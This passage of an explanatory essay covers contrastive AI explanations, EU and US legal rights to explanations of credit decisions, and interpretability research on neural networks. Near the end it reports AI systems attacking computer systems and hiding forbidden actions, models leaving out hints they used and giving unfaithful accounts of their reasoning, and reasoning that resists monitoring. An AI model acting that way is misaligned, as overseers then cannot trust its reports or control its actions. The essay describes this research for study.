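| None | 31% | 32% |
| AI with one-sided explanations | 58% | 39% |
| AI with contrast to a likely choice | 56% | 47% |
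| AI with contrast to the person's own choice | 57% | 43% |

People who saw a contrast with a likely choice learned more than those who saw one-sided explanations, but did not make better decisions while the AI was helping them. The difference between 47% and 39% was statistically significant. A contrast with the person's own choice did not do significantly better than one-sided explanations, even though nobody has to guess the foil, and it left people feeling less competent than either of the other two kinds did.

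Another group saw contrasts with a choice the researchers had picked at random. They got 41% right in the last tasks, which was not quite a statistically significant difference from 47%. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that a good foil teaches people more than a random one. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that even a random exercise was often a reasonable choice for the person in the story.

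When the AI gave wrong advice, participants followed it 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided or contrasted the advice with a likely choice. This was not a fair test of whether contrasts protect people from bad advice, because the alternative in the explanation was also wrong. A contrast might help more if it mentioned the right answer. The comparison with people who had no help is also a little uncertain, because the researchers excluded participants who got less than 20% right from the groups that had the AI, but not from the group that had no help. This makes the AI's help look somewhat better than it was, though it should not affect the comparison between kinds of explanation.

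These participants were more like a loan officer who gets advice from an AI than like Maria, who is affected by the decision. The last tasks also came immediately after the others, so we don't know how long people remembered what they had learned. Buçinca and colleagues expect contrasts to be most useful when there are several options, since the foil is more obvious in a yes-or-no decision. But Maria's question about her colleague shows that the foil may not be obvious even then.

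### A ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a blog post about the case, her credit score was in fact good. An Austrian court found that the agency had infringed the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court that had to enforce this judgment was unsure what the agency should do, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union.

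The Court answered on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Giving her the algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

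If Maria's lender sent her only its formula, she would not know what figures it had used. Suppose she had been with her employer for ten years, but the lender had recorded three years because the company had changed its name. She could discover the error only if the lender told her the figure. If it sent her both the formula and her three figures, she could work out nearly everything else herself. The Court's objection to formulas is much stronger for a model with thousands of terms, which she could not follow even if she had all her data.

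The German data-protection blog datenschutz-notizen quotes a passage in which the Court requires the explanation to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible". The agency can't meet this requirement just by being accurate, because whether an explanation is intelligible depends on who has to understand it. But the requirement does not extend to recourse. The statement that Maria needed an income of 54,000 fits what the Court says about different data, even though this true statement led her to change jobs too soon.

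If a company objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The Court also held that a country cannot have a law that generally denies people access when trade secrets are at stake.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask for a clear explanation of the part a high-risk AI system played in it, and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include assessing whether people are creditworthy. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

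The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards for high-risk systems were late, according to the recitals to its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists 27 July as the date the amendments entered into force. The rules for high-risk systems in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026.

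It is less clear whether people can already use Article 86. The amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and lists the exceptions. Article 86 is not among them, so the right appears to apply already. But the exceptions include the section of the Act that defines which systems are high-risk. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation under Article 86 before then.

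Maria might not be able to use Article 86 in any case. The Act is not meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, so it would probably not apply if the lender's staff chose the weights themselves. The GDPR could still apply, because it covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

### Specific reasons in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B, a lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender must give the principal reasons, and saying that she failed to reach the required score is not enough. According to the regulation's official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

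The commentary allows lenders to choose these reasons in various ways. For example, they can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for people who only just qualified. Both methods are forms of feature attribution, though the commentary is much older than SHAP.

The choice of method can change the reasons the lender gives Maria. Suppose, on average, people who only just qualify earn 42,000, have been in their jobs for seven years and owe 6,000. Compared with them, Maria loses eight points for job years, four for debt and two for income. If the lender gives two reasons, it will cite her income and job years under the first method, but her job years and debt under the second.

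The lender doesn't have to tell Maria how a factor counted against her, so "length of employment" would be an acceptable reason. She would not learn from it that ten years in the job would have been enough. Under the second method, the lender could also properly name her debt as a principal reason, even though it would still have refused her if she had owed nothing.

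## Explaining what a neural network did

We could not find out whether the drug cured Karl, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. This difficulty disappears with a neural network, a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers in the network until its outputs are good enough, without anyone writing its rules. Engineers can run the network on a picture or a sentence, change any number inside it, and run it again on the same input.

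Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare these engineers to a physicist who could see every atom and move it at will. The engineers can measure exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, yet they typically do not know how a network does what it does. Networks are therefore useful for studying what an explanation needs besides causal facts.

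### The pixels that are enough

An image classifier is a network that picks a label for a picture from a fixed list and gives that label a confidence between 0 and 1. Kelly and Chockler treat each pixel as a variable that is 1 if the pixel is visible and 0 if it is masked (painted over). They look for a set of pixels that still produces the original label when they mask all the others, but no longer does if they also mask any pixel in the set.

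No known method finds such sets quickly in every case, so their program approximates them. It ranks the pixels by how much they seem to contribute to the label, then reveals them in that order until the network gives the original label again. On average, the sets it found covered about 4% of the picture. With a ranking from LIME, the method that fits a simple model near one case, the sets covered about 14%. The size of such an explanation therefore depends partly on the search method.

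One classifier labelled a picture "ladybug" with a confidence of 0.46, and a small set of the picture's pixels was enough to produce that label. When Kelly and Chockler revealed a few more pixels (10 according to one passage of their paper, 20 according to another), the label changed to "adolescent newt", and with the whole picture visible it was "ladybug" again.

The first set of pixels is enough only if everything else stays masked. Halpern's definition requires an explanation to be enough in every situation the asker considers possible. Here the only situation is an otherwise blank picture, which is unlikely to be what someone has in mind when she asks about a photograph of a ladybug. Kelly and Chockler also define a stricter kind of explanation, which has to work under many maskings, but the researcher still chooses the maskings. The researcher's choice of mask colour matters too, because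 a black patch may resemble something the network recognises, so choosing the colour is like choosing which applicant to compare with Maria.

Pixels can be enough to produce a label without preserving the classifier's confidence in it. A classifier labelled another picture "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The pixels that were enough for this label gave it a confidence of only 0.04, still higher than that of any other label. Kelly and Chockler therefore also look for pixels that produce the label by themselves and whose removal changes it. For the washbasin, these pixels gave a confidence of about 0.76, higher than the whole picture did, and removing them changed the label to "toilet seat". The program had to reveal 82% of the picture to match the original confidence of 0.6. Each of the three sets correctly answers "which pixels explain the label?" under a different definition of explanation.

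Removing the important pixels from a picture can change its label, and the new label can suggest a foil. In a picture of a colobus monkey, the important pixels included the muzzle, and without them the classifier chose "guenon", another monkey. The muzzle therefore helps explain why the classifier chose "colobus" rather than "guenon". It may not help explain why the classifier chose a monkey rather than a dog.

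Kelly and Chockler say they do not mean to imply that causal explanations are more interpretable than other kinds. Training leads a network to use whatever cues reduce its errors, and people may not recognise those cues. Someone who sees 4% of the ladybug picture knows which pixels were enough, but not whether the network responded to the spots, the colour or a feature people have no word for.

### Swapping Texas for California

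To learn what a network responds to, researchers have to look inside it. Its basic units are neurons, arranged in layers, and each neuron's activity is a number that the network computes from earlier layers. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to translate these calculations into an algorithm that people can follow. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, say that explainability answers "why?" about a system's outputs, while interpretability answers "how?" about its workings. They also separate methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene on it. The difference matters because a pattern of activity may appear whenever a text is about Texas and still have no effect on what the network writes, just as a falling barometer precedes a storm without causing it.

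*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The paper investigates whether the model first identifies the state as Texas or has memorised the answer.

A single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore trained a replacement model with 30 million "features", units that more often stand for one recognisable concept, and traced how the features influenced each other. In the replacement model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

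This was only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by intervening on that model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model continued with something that was not a capital. Finally, they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found by using the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento".

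The last result is strong evidence that the Texas step is a cause of the answer, because the answer changed as the hypothesis predicted. But Lindsey and colleagues think the network also uses a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They also say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they saw a small fraction of what the network was doing.

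The problem of Suzy and Billy returns when a network has several routes to the same answer. Researchers may remove the part that produced an answer and get the same answer, because another part takes over. They may also find a route that produces the answer when they activate it, although the network can produce the answer without it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists this among the common gaps between what researchers show and what they conclude. A circuit is a group of connected parts that performs a task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour that researchers want to explain.

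An intervention can also put a network into a state it would never reach on its own. In 2023 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that this may activate a dormant pathway, which researchers then mistake for the one the network normally uses. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that an explanation found this way still lets us predict and control the network. That is a good reply for an engineer who wants control, but it doesn't help someone who asks why the network gave a particular answer yesterday, since a pathway that was dormant then did not cause the answer.

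### Matching a network to an algorithm

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more systematic test based on the theory of causal abstraction. Under this theory, a simple algorithm correctly describes a network if intervening on the algorithm's steps has the same effects as making matching interventions on the network.

Suppose a network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and has learned to output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. (Logicians call this "exclusive or".) It might be using this algorithm:

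A = 1 if at least one input is 1; otherwise A = 0

B = 0 if both inputs are 1; otherwise B = 1

output = 1 if A = 1 and B = 1; otherwise output = 0.

We suspect a certain neuron carries A. We run the network on the inputs 1 and 1 and record the neuron's activity. Then we run the network on 0 and 0, but set that neuron to the value we recorded. In the algorithm, A is now 1, because it comes from the first run, and B is 1, because the inputs in the second run are not both 1. The output should therefore be 1, although without this change the network outputs 0 for both pairs of inputs. If the network outputs 1, it passes the test. We repeat this with other pairs of inputs and other steps of the algorithm, and the share of matching outputs is the algorithm's score.

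The test can distinguish between algorithms that give the same outputs. Another such algorithm checks whether only the first input is 1, checks whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either check succeeds. If our neuron carried the result of the first check, the swap would leave the output at 0. We might therefore expect only one algorithm to pass the test.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found that two different algorithms can both match the same network perfectly. They trained a network on "exclusive or" with only two inner layers of three neurons each, so that they could search it exhaustively. They tried two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches in total, with the two algorithms matching in different places in the network.

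Researchers can also start from the network instead of an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still did the task without error. They then looked for ways to describe each neuron in a circuit as a logical step. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its activity is their sum. If we count any activity above 0.5 as "on", the neuron is on when at least one input is 1, but if we count only activity above 1.5, it is on only when both are. Each choice limits how we can describe later neurons, but many combinations remain. On average, a circuit had 536 consistent descriptions, so this one tiny network had more than 45,000.

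The problem is probably a little smaller than these numbers suggest. Some of the 85 circuits may just be others with spare connections added, which Halpern's definition of a cause would exclude. But Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest description still left more than one candidate. When they widened the inner layers from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

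It is less clear how many descriptions fit a large network. Training a small network on several tasks at once reduced the number of descriptions, perhaps because it had fewer neurons to spare for each task, though the decline stopped at about four tasks. A large language model uses the same neurons for many tasks, so it might have fewer descriptions too. But in a bigger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone.

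Researchers who use Geiger's test have to say which patterns of activity correspond to which steps of the algorithm. In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved a more general result. Under fairly mild assumptions, researchers can match any network to any algorithm if they allow arbitrarily complicated correspondences. Sutter and colleagues even got perfect scores on the test from language models with random parameters, which could not do the task at all. Researchers could allow only simple correspondences, but they would then need a reason to believe that networks store information in a simple way.

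Strictly speaking, an algorithm either is or is not a causal abstraction of a network. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a further limitation, because one account may capture a network's behaviour better than another, or explain only part of it.

### Whether there is one right account

All these accounts describe the neurons in the same way, and by Karimi's standard we already have the true causal model. They differ over which simpler description, if any, explains how the network works.

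Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a network's inner steps already contain an explanation of its behaviour, which researchers have to extract. They call an account of the network behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activity, layer by layer. The second standard rules out an account that reaches the same outputs through different steps. But the account that matches best is the full list of calculations, which nobody understands, so we have to give up some accuracy for simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that an explanation has to compress what it explains, but they add that a compressed computer file does not obviously help anyone understand its contents. They count as explanations only the compressions that do help, which makes explanation depend partly on the person who has to understand it.

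In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, discuss two research groups that gave inconsistent accounts of the same network, both apparently valid. To choose between such accounts, they recommend looking for qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, such as simplicity and success with new observations. Another is being hard to vary. They score an explanation E by

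log P(observations | E) − complexity of E

and call it hard to vary if no small change to it would raise the score. This counts against an account that someone has patched to fit awkward results. It can't guarantee a single winner, because two very different accounts may both be impossible to improve by small changes. We could pick the one with the higher score, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, there are several measures of simplicity and they may rank explanations differently.

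Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether there has to be one right way to divide a network into parts. Researchers who extract features often find that one broad feature splits into several narrower ones when they change their settings, and they worry about which version is real. Williams and colleagues compare this to biology, where one scientist may study a neuron's firing and another the channels in its membrane that make it fire. Neither level is the true one, and the more useful way to divide a network likewise depends on the goal, such as controlling its outputs or detecting deception.

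This is convincing about accounts at different levels, such as eyes and pixels, but less so as a reply to Méloux and colleagues, who deliberately compared accounts at the same level and with the same purpose. Even so, their accounts conflict only if each is supposed to be the algorithm that the network uses. If we treat them as summaries of the same neurons, several can be accurate, just as we can read the same neuron as indicating "at least one" or "both" depending on where we set the threshold. The choice between accounts matters when researchers have tested only some of the possible inputs, as is always the case with a large model. Two accounts that agree on those inputs may give different predictions for others, and researchers can then use a further experiment to choose between them.

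Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire, thinks researchers partly created this difficulty themselves. They began to extract features because neurons seemed to respond to arbitrary mixtures of things. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that most of these mixtures are not arbitrary. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself" as well. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the neuron responses had one main function and only 2–4% remained unexplained, though Cammarata says the figures depend on the chosen thresholds. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. If the new estimate is right, researchers have a good reason to use the network's own neurons as their variables. They would still have to decide which of many interpretable neurons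 to mention when explaining a particular output.

Some research teams no longer make a complete account their main goal. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team used to aim to fully understand its models' mechanisms, but over the past year has turned to work that could make AI safer within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others.

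One of Lindsey's reasons is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and people want to know what led to these incidents. Someone investigating an incident is asking about a single event, probably with a foil in mind, such as the model stopping when it met a restriction. She doesn't need to know how the whole model works. If she suspects that a sentence in the instructions made the difference, she can remove it and run the model again.

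### What a model writes about its own reasoning

A model's account of how it reached an answer can be wrong, so asking the model can't replace examining the network, though it is much easier. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path through the network estimates the sum roughly, while another works out the last digit exactly, and together they produce 95. But when asked how it got this answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

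The two paths caused the answer. The school method justifies it, since it proves that 95 is correct no matter how anyone arrived at it, but it is a false, though plausible, description of what Claude did. "Why 95?" can ask for either the cause or the justification, just as "why does David have it?" could be about the disease or the doctor's belief. A child learning to add needs the justification, while an engineer who wants to know whether Claude will make mistakes with larger numbers needs the cause.

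Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing sums internally. If so, we should expect its explanations to resemble what a person would say, whether or not they describe how Claude did the sum.

The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it can't have caused it. Many models now write out their reasoning first, and this text can affect the answer because the model processes it before continuing. Sometimes the text matches what happens inside the model. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation of which they found no trace. This is fairly weak evidence that it hadn't done the calculation, since their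 method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. They have better evidence from problems that came with a hint. Claude sometimes started from the suggested answer and looked for steps that would lead to it, but presented those steps as if they had led it to the answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured, from models' outputs alone, how often their written reasoning mentions a hint they used. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without hints, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had presumably caused the switch. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

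Reasoning that leaves out the hint may be a true but partial explanation, since the steps it includes may also have influenced the answer. But to explain why the model chose A rather than the answer it gave before, we need to know about the hint, which the text usually omits.

A model can follow a hint without mentioning it in writing, so its written reasoning may reveal more on problems that it can't solve without writing out the steps. Each generation of models seems to have fewer problems of this kind. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey gives this as another reason for Anthropic's change of priorities, because people who can't rely on what a model writes have to inspect its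 internal activity.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a language model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model turns a pattern of activity into a description, and another is used to reconstruct the pattern from the description alone. Both copies are trained to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. The description therefore has to contain information about the activity, but the training does not explicitly reward it for being true or easy to understand. Still, the descriptions read like plausible interpretations and became more informative during training.

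When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating its situation as a test, although it had not written so. They confirmed such findings with other methods, which was necessary because a plausible description can be false. Even a correct description shows only that the information was present. To find out whether the information affected the model's behavior, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the behavior changed.

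Suppose Maria's lender replaces its formula with a language model, which refuses her a loan and writes that she owes too much. If the lender's policy is to refuse people with debts like hers, her debt is a good justification for the refusal. To find out whether it also caused the refusal, the lender has to change her figures and run the model again. A manager deciding whether the refusal was proper needs only the justification. But if Maria is about to spend her savings on paying off the debt, she needs to know whether doing so would have changed the answer.
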